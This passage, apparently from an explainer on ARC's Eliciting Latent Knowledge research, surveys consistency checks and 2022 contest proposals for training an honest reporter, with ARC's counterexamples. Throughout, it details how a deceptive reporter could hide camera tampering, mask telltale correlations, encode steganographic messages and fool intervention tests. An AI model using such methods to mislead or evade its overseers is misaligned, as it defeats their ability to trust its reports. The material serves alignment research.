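The test is also hard to define. People's beliefs about probabilities contain errors, so the direct translator wouldn't match them exactly, and a test loose enough to allow for that might exclude nothing. The result also depends on which episodes the trainers average over. Christiano and colleagues left these problems open because, even with a simple test that the honest reporter passed perfectly, they wouldn't have known how to turn it into a training algorithm.

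### Comparing answers about different episodes

A more demanding test compares the reporter's answers across episodes. This can reveal inconsistencies even when the answers about each episode look reasonable on their own.

Suppose the actions in two episodes are nearly identical, but the photograph over the lens hangs askew in the first and straight in the second. The human simulator reports tampering only in the first, while the direct translator reports it in both. Someone who compared the simulator's answers might wonder how such a small change in the actions could have prevented the tampering.

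The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses a proposal of this type. A system that takes over a camera has to specify what the camera will show. If it had specified something slightly different, such as a physically impossible scene, its actions would have been almost the same but anyone could have noticed the tampering. So people might recognise hidden tampering by its similarity to obvious tampering, without understanding how either works. The two kinds of tampering might also begin with the same steps, in which case people could interrupt the plan partway and run an experiment that shows something is wrong.

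The counterexample is a plan for hidden tampering that fails if any of its actions is changed. Before starting, the AI computes a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly be different if any of the actions were. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the hash. If somebody changes action 34,279 to make the tampering visible, the power goes off and no tampering takes place, so no similar plan carries out the tampering visibly. In a less contrived case, the surroundings might be chaotic enough that a change at step 17 affects which actions are possible at step 140. The Alignment Research Center claims only that such cases are possible. These cases are also a problem for a related idea from its 2022 contest, that a reporter's answers should change gradually between similar situations.

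Christiano and colleagues worked out another test in more detail, which looks for patterns over many episodes and doesn't need matched pairs. They expected this test to be harder for the human simulator because it gives the most convincing answers it can for each input without considering its answers to others. If the trainers compare randomly chosen episodes, a bad reporter may have to consider what it would answer in many other episodes before it answers in this one, since it can't predict which ones they will choose. With only 100 yes-or-no details, there are $2^{100}$ possible episodes, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. The direct translator can ignore all the other episodes because its answers come from the predictor's own account of each one. Combined with a penalty on computation time, the test might make honesty the fastest way to get a low loss.

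The idea is familiar from police work, where detectives question witnesses separately so that they can't adjust their stories to one another. Christiano and colleagues compare it to a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover that may be lying. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it can't convince the verifier of anything that a computer with that much memory couldn't have checked. If there are two provers who can't communicate, neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. They can agree on a strategy in advance, but their answers have to be consistent whatever the verifier asks, and in general they can't work out such a strategy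 even in exponential time. With two provers, the verifier can therefore check a much wider class of claims.

In the comparison, the reporter's computation on each input is a separate witness. The theorem makes it plausible that keeping false answers consistent takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't show this for questions about diamonds and cameras. The theorem's verifier asks questions designed so that false claims rarely pass, and nobody has designed such questions for a reporter.

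### A correlation that the simulator creates

For the test on many episodes, the trainers choose a quantity $Q$ and a list of its possible values. The predictor generates episodes, the reporter picks the value that best describes each one, and the program counts the answers. Write $D_r(Q)$ for the resulting distribution and $I$ for a person's judgement of how implausible it is that a direct translator would produce it. The penalty is

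$$R(r) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\,I\big(Q, D_r(Q)\big)\,\big]$$

Nobody has to label the individual answers, so the test can include episodes that people don't understand. Choosing $Q$ at random would waste most of the effort, and Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for quantities on which the reporter is likely to fail.

In one example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that it looks as if nothing happened. Some of the vault's action sequences also have an innocuous-looking property $X$, such as repeatedly accessing a particular memory location, which can corrupt nearby locations and so begin to corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this and assigns tampering a 49% probability when $X$ is present. People can notice $X$, perhaps with a lot of work, but they don't know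 why it matters and still assign tampering a 1% probability.

Write $T$ for tampering, $S$ for a successful defence, which keeps the diamond safe, and $L$ for footage in which the diamond looks safe. $L$ occurs if either $T$ or $S$ does. If $T$ and $S$ are independent, people and the predictor give it the probabilities

$$P_H(L \mid X) = 1 - 0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.0199$$

$$P_{AI}(L \mid X) = 1 - 0.51 \times 0.99 = 0.4951$$

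which Christiano and colleagues round to 2% and 50%.

The direct translator reads both events off the latent state. It reports tampering in 49% of the episodes with $X$, a successful defence in 1%, and both in $0.49 \times 0.01 = 0.49\%$.

The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor but its explanation of the footage from the human net. When the diamond looks safe, its answers therefore have the joint distribution

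$$P_{\text{sim}}(T, S \mid X) = P_H(T, S \mid L, X)\; P_{AI}(L \mid X)$$

A person who sees the diamond on the screen thinks that either the vault stopped the robber or someone tampered with the camera, and has no reason to prefer one explanation. It would be a remarkable coincidence if both had happened. She assigns a probability of $0.0099/0.0199 = 49.75\%$ to tampering alone, the same to a defence alone, and $0.0001/0.0199 = 0.50\%$ to both. Multiplying these by 0.4951 gives 24.63%, 24.63% and 0.25%. This assumes that the simulator's answers vary in proportion to her probabilities, rather than always giving the same explanation.

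| Out of 10,000 episodes with $X$ | What people expect | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering and successful defence | 1 | 49 | 25 |
| Tampering only | 99 | 4,851 | 2,463 |
| Successful defence only | 99 | 51 | 2,463 |
| Neither | 9,801 | 5,049 | 5,049 |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the simulator's probability that both events happen, which appears to be a slip. They get its 25% for tampering by multiplying the 50% probability the person assigns to tampering after seeing the diamond by the predictor's 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. The same method gives $0.5\% \times 50\% = 0.25\%$ for both events, so they seem to have left out the second factor. Their argument still holds, because the simulator reports each event in about 25% of episodes, and independent events with that frequency would happen together in about 6% of episodes, far more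 than either 0.5% or 0.25%.

In the translator's answers, the diamond is safe in 1% of episodes whether or not there was tampering. In the simulator's answers, it is safe in 1% of episodes with tampering and 33% of those without. The correlation coefficient between tampering and safety in the simulator's answers is therefore about −0.32, where 0 would mean the two were independent and −1 that they were perfect opposites. This would show up quickly. If the two were independent, about six of every 100 episodes with $X$ would have both tampering and a safe diamond, but the simulator's answers would usually contain none. If only one episode in a thousand had $X$, however, the trainers would have to generate 100,000 episodes to get those 100, so they would need a more efficient way to find them.

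The general rule is short. If people give the events probabilities $p$ and $s$ and regard them as independent, and if $h$ and $a$ are the probabilities that people and the predictor give to $L$, then the simulator reports $T$ with probability $pa/h$, $S$ with probability $sa/h$ and both with probability $psa/h$. The last figure, divided by what independence would imply, is

$$\frac{psa/h}{(pa/h)(sa/h)} = \frac{h}{a}$$

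In the example this ratio is $0.0199/0.4951$, or about 0.04, so the two events coincide about 1/25 as often as they would if they were independent. When people overestimate the chance that the diamond will look safe, the ratio is above 1 and the correlation is positive. Suppose people gave each event a 10% chance, while the predictor assigned a probability of only 2% to a safe-looking diamond. In 10,000 episodes, the simulator would report tampering in about 105, a successful defence in about 105, and both in about 11. If the events were independent, both would occur in only about one episode.

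The trainers therefore need to know which direction to penalize. They can ask about four properties at once ($X$, tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe) and count how often each of the 16 combinations occurs. Either reporter can tell them whether the diamond looks safe, so the counts show that it looks safe in half of the episodes with $X$, while people expected 2%.

The argument doesn't require tampering and defending to be independent. If the vault had the resources to tamper or to defend but not both, the translator's answers would also be negatively correlated, with a coefficient of about −0.10. If people also knew of this limit, the simulator's coefficient would be about −0.33. Christiano and colleagues expect the simulator's correlation to be more negative than the translator's whenever the predictor assigns a higher probability to a safe-looking diamond than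 people do. They regard these correlations as a distinctive by-product of using the human's model to reason about footage that came from a different model.

### A reporter that hides the correlation

A bad reporter can learn to remove the by-product. Christiano and colleagues sketch how it might do so:

1. It runs the human simulator on the current episode to get probabilities for the variables in the human net.
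2. It searches for three properties $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ such that $X$ is true of the episode and the plain simulator's answers about $Y$ and $Z$ would be strongly correlated, in either direction, whenever $X$ is true.
3. It works out the direction of the correlation, for which it has to know whether people overestimate or underestimate some observation when $X$ is true.
4. It shifts its probabilities for $Y$ and $Z$ to push the correlation the other way, but leaves its predictions about the footage alone.
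5. It repeats this with other triples until it has lowered the loss by more than simulating a human had raised it.

In the example, $Y$ is tampering and $Z$ is a successful defence. The bad reporter can leave its answers unchanged when the screen shows no diamond. When the screen shows one, the plain simulator reports both events in 0.5% of cases. If the bad reporter raises this to about 17% and splits the remaining cases equally between $Y$ alone and $Z$ alone, then out of 10,000 episodes with $X$ it reports both events in about 838 and each event alone in about 2,057. Each event now occurs in 28.9% of the answers and both occur in 8.4%, which is 28.9% of 28.9%, so the two are no longer correlated.

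The answers are no more truthful than before. The reporter says the diamond is safe in almost 2,900 of the 10,000 episodes, though the vault actually saved it in only 100. The reporter also doesn't have to compare episodes while it answers, because it follows one rule for every episode with $X$, and that rule sets in advance how often each answer should come up.

A person may mark down the adjusted answer, because she would find it very unlikely that the vault had both tampered with the camera and stopped the robber in any single episode. However, she is also unsure which of the two happened, and the trainers only score answers that people are confident about.

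Worse, the bad reporter might look more consistent than the honest one. If the trainers penalize negative correlations, a reporter that overcorrects and produces positive ones could get a lower penalty than the honest translator, whose events are independent. Ideally the translator would get the lowest possible penalty, but this is hard to arrange because the human net contains real mistakes, which an honest reporter will contradict. For instance, the translator reports tampering in 49% of episodes with $X$, where people expect 1%. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this rules out consistency penalties altogether.

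They also called their list of steps a rough sketch. To be sure that a particular penalty failed, they would want to write out both the penalty and the bad reporter precisely and confirm that the reporter gets a low loss.

### Finding people's mistakes without running the predictor

Even if a bad reporter can pass the test, the time penalty might still favour the translator. Most of the bad reporter's extra work depends only on the human model, so it takes negligible time compared with direct translation if the predictor is large enough. The exception is finding the direction of the correlation. To learn that $X$ makes a safe-looking diamond more common than people think, the reporter would apparently have to run the predictor on several inputs with $X$.

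Suppose the human net has $N$ nodes, the predictor has $10^{12}N$, and running or reading a net takes one operation per node. The translator needs $10^{12}N$ operations to read the whole predictor once. A reporter that ran the predictor on 100 inputs would need $10^{14}N$, a hundred times as many, so the time penalty would select the translator.

Christiano and colleagues found a way around this too. There might be a model of intermediate size that understands a little more than people do. Where it disagrees with the human model, the human model is probably wrong, so the bad reporter can use it to look for people's mistakes without running the predictor. They suggest a model of $2N$ nodes. A reporter could run it a million times in $2 \times 10^6 N$ operations, which is 1/500,000 of what the translator needs.

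The intermediate model doesn't have to be very accurate. It might include the fact that repeated memory access can corrupt a camera but underestimate how often, and so predict a safe-looking diamond in 20% of the episodes with $X$ when the true figure is 49.5%. A correction based on 20% would still weaken the correlation from −0.32 to about −0.21, and a more accurate model would weaken it further.

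The builder could look for mistakes that only the full predictor reveals. The trainers can find them by running the predictor on many episodes and counting, and they only need to do this once. But the reporter could then store the result in its parameters, because training favors any change that lowers the penalty. The direction of a correlation takes a single bit to store, so the list would be small unless the trainers could keep finding new properties that it didn't cover. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no great recipe for inventing either consistency checks or hard training questions.

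They also doubt consistency penalties more generally, because of two suspicions. The first is that there is always some way to cheat. If there weren't, the consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, which seems wrong to them. People usually need something more to choose between several consistent stories, such as a preference for simple models that have worked in the past. The Alignment Research Center noted in its contest results that when tampering is plausible, the observations leave many facts undetermined, including whether there was any tampering.

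They also suspect that cheating will sometimes be quick, for the same reason that the time penalty can fail. The amount of work cheating takes depends mostly on the human model and may not grow with the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives direct translation a large computational advantage. That seems fair, since the bad reporter above defeats one family of checks and relies on an intermediate model that the breaker is free to assume but that needn't exist. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training on feedback about behaviour can't guarantee honesty. This doesn't settle the question either, because their result concerns strategies that are indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, and a consistency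 penalty is meant to distinguish between such agents.

### Requiring several reporters to agree

Another possibility is to check reporters against one another. In the 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center considered proposals to train several reporters on different data, or from different random starting points, and select those that agreed with the rest. This has some intuitive appeal because a question can have many wrong answers but only one true one. If the bad reporters all made different mistakes, the honest ones would be the largest group in agreement.

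The bad reporters in ARC's counterexamples make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose three of ten reporters are direct translators and seven are human simulators. When the careful robber from the earlier example steals the diamond without leaving a clue, the simulators answer that the diamond is in the room and the translators answer that it isn't. Each simulator agrees with six of the nine other reporters and each translator agrees with two, so a rule that keeps the reporters that agree with the most others discards the translators.

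Training the simulators on labels from different people wouldn't help much. The simulators would copy different mistakes, so they would disagree about some ordinary episodes. But they would agree about the dangerous episodes, because those are the ones in which nobody could notice anything wrong.

The Alignment Research Center made two objections to requiring agreement. First, it can help only if the group already includes direct translators, and producing even one would solve most of the problem. Second, if training favors some human simulators over direct translators, requiring agreement will tend to help those simulators more, even when the group is large enough to contain a few translators.

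Economists and computer scientists have studied the same weakness in people. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, analysed a method in which two people receive the same input and earn more the more closely their answers match. They found that it draws out the pair's common knowledge, meaning what each knows, knows that the other knows, and so on. It doesn't reward truthful answers as such. Someone who notices a tiny tear at the edge of the photograph, but doubts that her partner has seen it, can expect to earn more by answering that the diamond is there. Reporters don't play for money, but selecting them for agreement puts similar pressure on their answers. One obvious way for them to agree is to report what a person would conclude from the footage.

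Shared mistakes are a practical concern with current language models. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, tested whether polling many models, or the same model many times, made answers more truthful on questions whose answers are hard to check. Across several question-answering and forecasting tasks it usually didn't, because the models often gave the same wrong answer. The paper suggests that polling may still be useful for flagging questions that need further checking.

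That is closer to the emergency plan of Christiano and colleagues, in which a single alarming answer counts. If three of the ten reporters were translators, or even one, the owner would hear about the careful robber. Selecting for agreement first would remove the reporters whose answers could have warned him.

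## Repairs proposed in the 2022 prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a prize contest in January and February 2022, and one of the many ideas it received was to select reporters that agree with one another. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had published so far, so that the breaker would have to assume something new about the test case. The rules listed nine features from those counterexamples that the test case could have all at once. Entrants could also argue that some of these features were impossible or couldn't occur together.

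The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for an idea that was new to it and especially promising or hard to break, but nobody won that much. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the 30 proposals that arrived before 14 January won a total of $70,000.

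ARC had a counterexample to each main type of entry, and it gave prizes to proposals whose counterexample needed an extra assumption. A prize therefore didn't mean that ARC expected the proposal to work. This criterion is sensible, because each new assumption gives a builder another chance to show that the breaker's counterexample is inconsistent. ARC gave honourable mentions to good entries that failed to a counterexample already on the list, or to one that needed no real extra assumption. It admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, and warned that not winning a prize wasn't a reliable sign of a proposal's value.

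### Rewarding answers that vary

When the footage is identical whether the diamond is stolen or safe, only the direct translator's answers differ between the two cases. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or sensitive to changes in the latent state.

One way to measure this is the entropy of the answers, which is the average number of bits it takes to record an answer for somebody who has already seen the footage. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$ of a yes, it is

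$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If a thief has secretly taken the diamond in 1% of the episodes that look safe, the translator's answers about whether the diamond is there have an entropy of about 0.08 bits. The simulator's answers have zero entropy because it always says the diamond is there.

But a bad reporter can earn this reward without determining anything about the diamond. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, it treats the latent state as a random seed, a number from which a program generates random-looking choices. The reporter predicts which courses of events a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, and uses the seed to pick one. For example, if a person thinks there is a 50% chance that a guard is off camera, the reporter might answer yes whenever the sum of a few latent values is even. Its answers to that question have an entropy of one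 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. When people are confident, it still gives the answer they approve of.

Adding up a few latent values takes little time and few parameters, so if the human simulator was much simpler and faster than the translator before, it still is. The breaker needs no new assumption. None of these entries received more than an honourable mention.

### Rewarding answers that help another AI

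The seeded simulator's answers vary, but they are hard to use, because an answer such as "there is a guard off camera" reveals almost nothing about the latent values behind it. Many entrants therefore proposed training a second AI on the reporter's answers and rewarding the reporter when the second AI did its task well. Usually the task was to guess the predictor's activations, the values inside its network. In other versions, the second AI had to forecast footage, or to attack or defend the sensors. The Alignment Research Center listed 29 winning entries by type, and 16 were of this kind.

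The idea is most plausible if the second AI has limited computing power. Otherwise it might work backwards from the seeded answers to the latent values, which would make the random-looking answers useful.

Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar proposed a design in which the part of the system that forecasts the video must get its information by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. A human simulator passes on less of what the system knows than a translator does, so its answers lead to worse forecasts in any training episode that takes more than human understanding to predict. They acknowledged that the design might make the system less competitive, especially if the trainers also had to keep the answers short. This is a drawback under ARC's rules, which require the new system to forecast about as well as the one it replaces. In a discussion of the contest, one respondent supposed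 that training a reporter takes a tenth of the resources needed to train the predictor. Doubling the reporter's share would then be acceptable, but making the predictor use human concepts might greatly reduce its ability.

The simplest versions fail because of steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. If the reporter has eight ways of phrasing a yes, its choice of phrase can carry three bits, and the second AI can learn what each phrase stands for. A thousand such answers would give the second AI 3,000 bits about the latent state, however little a person learned from them. The reporter can also use questions that people can't answer. If the true answer is yes in 99% of cases, an honest answer carries about 0.08 bits, but an answer the reporter chooses freely can carry a full bit. ARC believed that such channels are essentially always available, so it didn't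 count them as an extra assumption.

Better entries tried to close these channels by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers, removing variations in wording, or checking that its answers were consistent. Varma and Kumar, with Krakovna, suggested penalizing long answers, answers with high entropy and questions that don't sound human. *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts* proposes a "Synonymizer", a model that rewrites a text or picture, preserving only its meaning. An AI would have to pass its notes to itself through this model. The trainers would also swap notes between several separately trained AIs, because each would probably have developed a different private code. The entrant expected the codes to converge eventually, and thought it might be very hard to make such a complicated system competitive.

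A reporter can get around these repairs by hiding the message in the meaning of its answers. It chooses among the complete, consistent stories that a person would believe after seeing the footage, and its choice encodes the message. In ARC's simplest example, the reporter can describe events on the far side of the moon in any way, because they have no bearing on any other answer. The trainers could leave out obviously irrelevant questions, but where tampering is plausible, even the reporter's answer about tampering could carry part of the message.

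The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wasn't sure that this was computationally feasible. If the footage leaves 50 unrelated facts open, a story can easily carry 50 bits. But if every fact constrains several others, the reporter has to search for a consistent story that carries the right message, and the second AI has to decode it. The breaker must therefore assume a case in which both can be done efficiently. ARC considered this a substantive extra assumption and awarded prizes to the entries that required the breaker to make it. In reply to a reader, one of the designers of the question-asking system agreed that a simple remedy like an entropy penalty doesn't solve the general problem.

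One entrant avoided hidden messages by reversing the direction. The trainers would teach a model to generate the predictor's latent state $z$ from a question $q$ and its answer $A$. To answer a new question, they would ask which answer makes the actual latent state most likely:

$$P(A \mid q, z) \propto P(A \mid q)\, P(z \mid q, A)$$

In this proposal, people supply the answers in training, so the model can't hide a message in them. The entrant argued that an honest model can go straight from "a diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond, while a bad one must also work out which other situations would have led a person to give that answer. A respondent from ARC found this more promising than the versions that steganography defeats, but had two worries. A single yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information about an enormous latent state, so training might produce a model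 that ignores the answer. The model might also exploit cases in which the predictor computes what a person will believe before it computes what is true, as with the careful robber. The respondent had only sketched this second counterexample and wanted to think about it more.

In another variant, the predictor could save work by handing part of its reasoning to an AI that is very good at inference in the human net. The reporter would translate the situation into human terms for this helper and translate its conclusions back. A human simulator would gain nothing, since it would already have done the helper's reasoning. But the reporter could instead describe an imaginary room containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs and whose output determines what happens next. The helper would then do that calculation for the predictor, and the description would contain almost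 no information about the real vault.

Making the reporter useful to a person works even less well. The simulator bases its answers on the finished forecast, and the world it describes behaves as people expect, so a person who relied on its answers would predict the video very well.

### Requiring continuity

A human simulator's answers can change abruptly when hardly anything in the world has changed. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a robber steals the diamond while covering the camera with a screen that shows the undisturbed room. In a series of attempts, the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. At 300 frames a second, the camera's frames are 3.3 milliseconds apart. The ninth attempt takes 3.9 milliseconds, so at least one frame catches the screen going up. The tenth takes just under two milliseconds and can fit between two frames.

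The translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The simulator's answer is that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth.

This is because the simulator works backwards, from the footage to the world. With a continuous function, small changes in the input make only small changes in the output, but the function's inverse can still jump. For example, as the angle of a clock hand increases from 0 up to but not including 360 degrees, its tip moves smoothly around the dial. But the angle calculated from the tip's position jumps from nearly 360 degrees just before twelve o'clock to 0 degrees at twelve.

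This suggests a penalty on reporters whose answers jump. The trainers look for pairs of latent states $z$ and $z'$ that are less than some small distance $\delta$ apart, and ask about things that people expect to change gradually, such as the position of an object. One version of the penalty is

$$R(r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,r(q,z) - r(q,z')\,\big| \;\Big|\; \lVert z - z'\rVert < \delta\,\Big]$$

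If the robber ends up 40 metres away, the simulator's answer about the diamond's position changes by 40 metres between the ninth and tenth attempts, while the translator's answer hardly changes. So the penalty favours the translator, provided that similar worlds have similar latent states.

The breaker assumes that a small change in the predictor's latent state can correspond to a large change in the world. Suppose the predictor describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but can greatly change what it describes. If the camera is frozen on a picture of the diamond, the footage is the same whether the latent state contains "the robber took the diamond" or "the robber did not take the diamond". Between these two states, the translator's answer about the diamond's position jumps by 40 metres while the simulator's stays the same, so the penalty selects the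 simulator.

The way a predictor stores numbers can cause the same problem. If it stores a distance in binary, changing the first digit of 0000 moves an object from 0 to 8 metres, while moving the object from 7 to 8 metres changes all four digits, from 0111 to 1000. A reporter that translates this code honestly must sometimes give very different answers for states that differ by only one digit.

Continuity earned a prize because none of the earlier counterexamples needed an assumption about whether the predictor's code was continuous. Assuming that the code is discontinuous isn't far-fetched, though, since written language and computer files are discontinuous too.

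The trainers might try to give the predictor a smoother code by requiring that the footage depend continuously on the latent state, or that the state change continuously over time. It isn't clear that every predictor has such a code, and requiring one might make its forecasts worse. The Alignment Research Center objects more directly that the quantities the trainers would use to enforce smoothness can themselves change abruptly. In its example, gradual changes in a ball's momentum lead to abrupt changes in its position a few seconds later. A ball rolling up a hill at 2.00 metres per second might roll back, while one at 2.01 metres per second might go over the top. An honest reporter must then give very different positions for two almost identical starting states.

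A theft can depend on details this small. If the robber succeeds only when a guard looks away a moment too soon, a slight change in timing can change whether the diamond is stolen, and the translator's answer changes abruptly with it. The trainers need a definition of continuity under which the translator's answers jump less than the simulator's, for any predictor the breaker might choose. ARC had neither seen nor found such a definition.

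### Limiting what the reporter can read

The penalty on depending on downstream values was an earlier attempt to exploit the fact that the two reporters need different parts of the predictor. Several entrants looked for other ways to exploit it. The Alignment Research Center grouped their proposals by who decides what the reporter reads.

In the adaptive version, the reporter chooses which activations to read, and the trainers penalize it for reading too many. Alternatively, they train another model, a reconstructor, to predict the footage from those activations, and penalize the reporter if the prediction succeeds. Both penalties fail in the case of the careful robber, because a few activations may show that nobody will notice the theft without being enough to reconstruct the footage. The reporter can then give a wrong answer without being penalized. ARC thought this counterexample had the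 same structure as its earlier one but wasn't technically identical, so it was unclear whether these entries deserved prizes. Most of them also contained other ideas that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat.

In the fixed version, each question has its own small set of activations, and the reporter may read only those. This could work if the predictor always stored facts about the vault in the same place. But a predictor might keep a list of claims in some internal language and add each one as it came up. The claim about the diamond could be the 12th item in one episode and the 90,000th in the next, depending on unimportant details. No small fixed set of activations would then reliably contain the claim, so a translator restricted to such a set couldn't answer. This counterexample requires the breaker to assume a predictor with no predictable layout. If the builder lets the reporter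 search for the right claim, the adaptive counterexample applies again.

In the random version, the trainers give each of many reporters a random selection of activations. They hope that some selections will be enough for translation but not for simulation, so that at least a few reporters are honest. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. For example, the predictor might store its information so redundantly that almost any 10% of the activations reveals the footage, while it takes 40% to locate the diamond. Any reporter that sees enough to translate could then also simulate. The trainers could select activations in cleverer patterns, but ARC expected the same counterexamples to apply.

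### Compressing the predictor's state

The trainers could compress the latent state instead of hiding some of its values. They would train a model, the compressor, to turn the latent state into a summary $Z$, and the reporter would read only $Z$. The summary must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions $S$, and as little else as possible. To limit the rest, the trainers could penalize the size of $Z$, or train a reconstructor to predict the footage from $Z$ and penalize the compressor when the reconstructor succeeds. They couldn't expect the reconstructor to fail completely, since anyone who knows that the diamond is in the room can make a good guess at what the camera shows.

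The aim is to remove the details that the human simulator needs to work out what a person would conclude, such as a photograph hanging slightly askew. The footage might take up 100 million bits, whereas the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions take at most 100. If $Z$ keeps the facts about the diamond and discards the footage, a reporter that tries to imitate a spectator has to guess what the spectator saw, so answering honestly should be the better strategy.

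However, the compressor still sees everything, so it can simulate the person instead. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, it first runs the human simulator to calculate how likely a person would consider each possible combination of answers to $S$. It then records the result in the most efficient code possible. This summary is useless for predicting anything that doesn't follow from the answers, as the trainers wanted, but it reproduces all the person's mistakes.

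The table compares this summary with two honest ones, using invented sizes and the case of the careful robber.

| Contents of the summary $Z$ | Size in bits | Is the diamond in the room? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent values that a translator would need | 1,000,000 | No |
| True answers to 100 questions | 100 | No |
| Answers a person would give to the same 100 questions | 100 | **Yes** |

A size penalty eliminates the first summary, which has to keep a lot of information that means nothing to people because it leaves the translating to the reporter. The penalty can't separate the other two summaries, because the true answers and the person's answers are the same on every training question. The compressor can therefore learn either translation or simulation, as the reporter could before.

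The move may still help the builder, because the simulator's task has become harder. An ordinary human simulator answers one question at a time. To find the most efficient code, the compressor has to account for how the answers to all the questions relate to each other. The most naive version would list every possible world. With 100 yes-or-no questions there are $2^{100}$ combinations of answers, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a computer that checked $10^{18}$ of them a second would need about 40,000 years. ARC said it wasn't clear whether its counterexample was computationally feasible, and that compression did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder.

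To rescue the counterexample, the breaker has to assume that the compressor can get close to the best code with little computation. Suppose people regard the 100 questions as 20 unrelated groups of five. The compressor can then deal with each group separately and has to consider only $20 \times 2^5 = 640$ combinations. ARC thought that such tricks exist in some settings, but counted relying on them as a further pessimistic assumption. Two entries of this kind won prizes.

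The trainers choose $S$, so they could look for questions that don't divide up so neatly. If the 100 questions fell into four groups of 25, the compressor would have to consider about 134 million combinations, and if all the questions were connected, it would have to consider $2^{100}$. The breaker would then look for another approximation, but nobody has shown that one always exists.

Direct translation is one way to avoid the search. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a compressor can look up the true answers instead of considering every combination. It remains an open question whether a shortcut based on human beliefs would be better. The Alignment Research Center expected that in practice the best compressor would do something like direct translation in some places and imitation in others. That would be good enough for the vault's owner only if the compressor used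 direct translation for questions about tampering.

### Intervening on the predictor

Abram Demski's entry, the only winner of its type, tested a reporter by altering the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The predictor generates an episode, and a person questions the reporter about it.
2. The person, or a random choice, picks a question and a different answer, such as "What if the diamond were not in the room?"
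3. A search finds the smallest change to the latent state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. The predictor recomputes everything downstream of that change.
5. The reporter answers further questions about the altered state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

A translator reads the diamond's location from a value upstream. Changing this value moves the diamond, and the predictor then works out what follows from its absence. A simulator depends on the footage, which the predictor computes last, so the search has to change the picture to get the new answer, and almost nothing downstream is left to recompute. The person could also ask for a state in which the diamond is gone but the footage looks the same. No such state exists for a plain human simulator, because its answers depend only on the footage. She can therefore test the reporter on hidden thefts without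 understanding how anyone would carry one out.

The procedure works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, because the search can then target those variables. A predictor that keeps its claims in an unpredictable order has no such sets, so it is hard to say what the smallest change is, and a bad reporter can exploit this.

The bad reporter in ARC's counterexample monitors one part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person as usual. If somebody has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the imaginary situation and simulates a person who knows about that situation. Changing 20 values in the signal might be enough to encode "the diamond is gone", whereas a realistic theft would change thousands, so the search alters only the signal. The reporter's further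 answers all fit the imaginary situation, so the person finds them plausible.

Demski suggested penalizing a reporter that always looks in the same place for such messages. According to a later explanation of his proposal, the reporter could spread them throughout the predictor. The explanation also describes a version in which the reporter itself proposes the change. In that version, a bad reporter could propose a change that is larger than necessary and shows up in the footage, so that an ordinary simulation of the spectator would produce the expected answers. All these replies require a more elaborate bad reporter than the earlier counterexamples did.

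### Training a sequence of reporters

So far the trainers have had to find an honest reporter for a predictor that is already large and alien. Three winning entries approached it gradually. The trainers build a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, and train reporters $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_N$ to go with them. They don't penalize a reporter for being complicated, only for being a complicated change from its predecessor:

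$$R(r_{k+1}) = K(r_{k+1} \mid r_k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the new reporter to somebody who already has the old one.

For a sufficiently simple predictor, direct translation may be the simplest or fastest way to answer questions, so the first reporter has a good chance of being honest. If it is, later training starts from an honest reporter. Suppose the human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits, and the translator grows from 100,000 bits to 10,000,000 over 99 steps. A penalty on the length of the final reporter would select the simulator, which is a tenth as long as the final translator. But if the trainers penalize each change separately, training keeps the translator at every step, because each step adds only 100,000 bits to it, while switching to the simulator would take 1,000,000.

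The trainers have to finalize each reporter before they train the next. If they instead minimized the sum of all the changes, one early switch to the simulator would take 1,000,000 bits and the 99 honest updates would take 9,900,000, so training would favor the simulator.

The Alignment Research Center connects this strategy with an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers. On this view, if developers make a system honest early in training, it will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates and becoming dishonest would take a larger one.

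The breaker needs a step that the trainers can't make smaller. ARC proposes that the predictor might acquire a new mode, a fundamentally different way of predicting the world. In the Game of Life, one mode might track individual cells and another might track gliders, and there may be no obvious intermediate between them. The predictor itself can still change gradually. It averages the forecasts of both modes and slowly increases the weight $w$ of the new one:

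$$\text{forecast} = (1-w)\cdot\text{old mode} + w\cdot\text{new mode}$$

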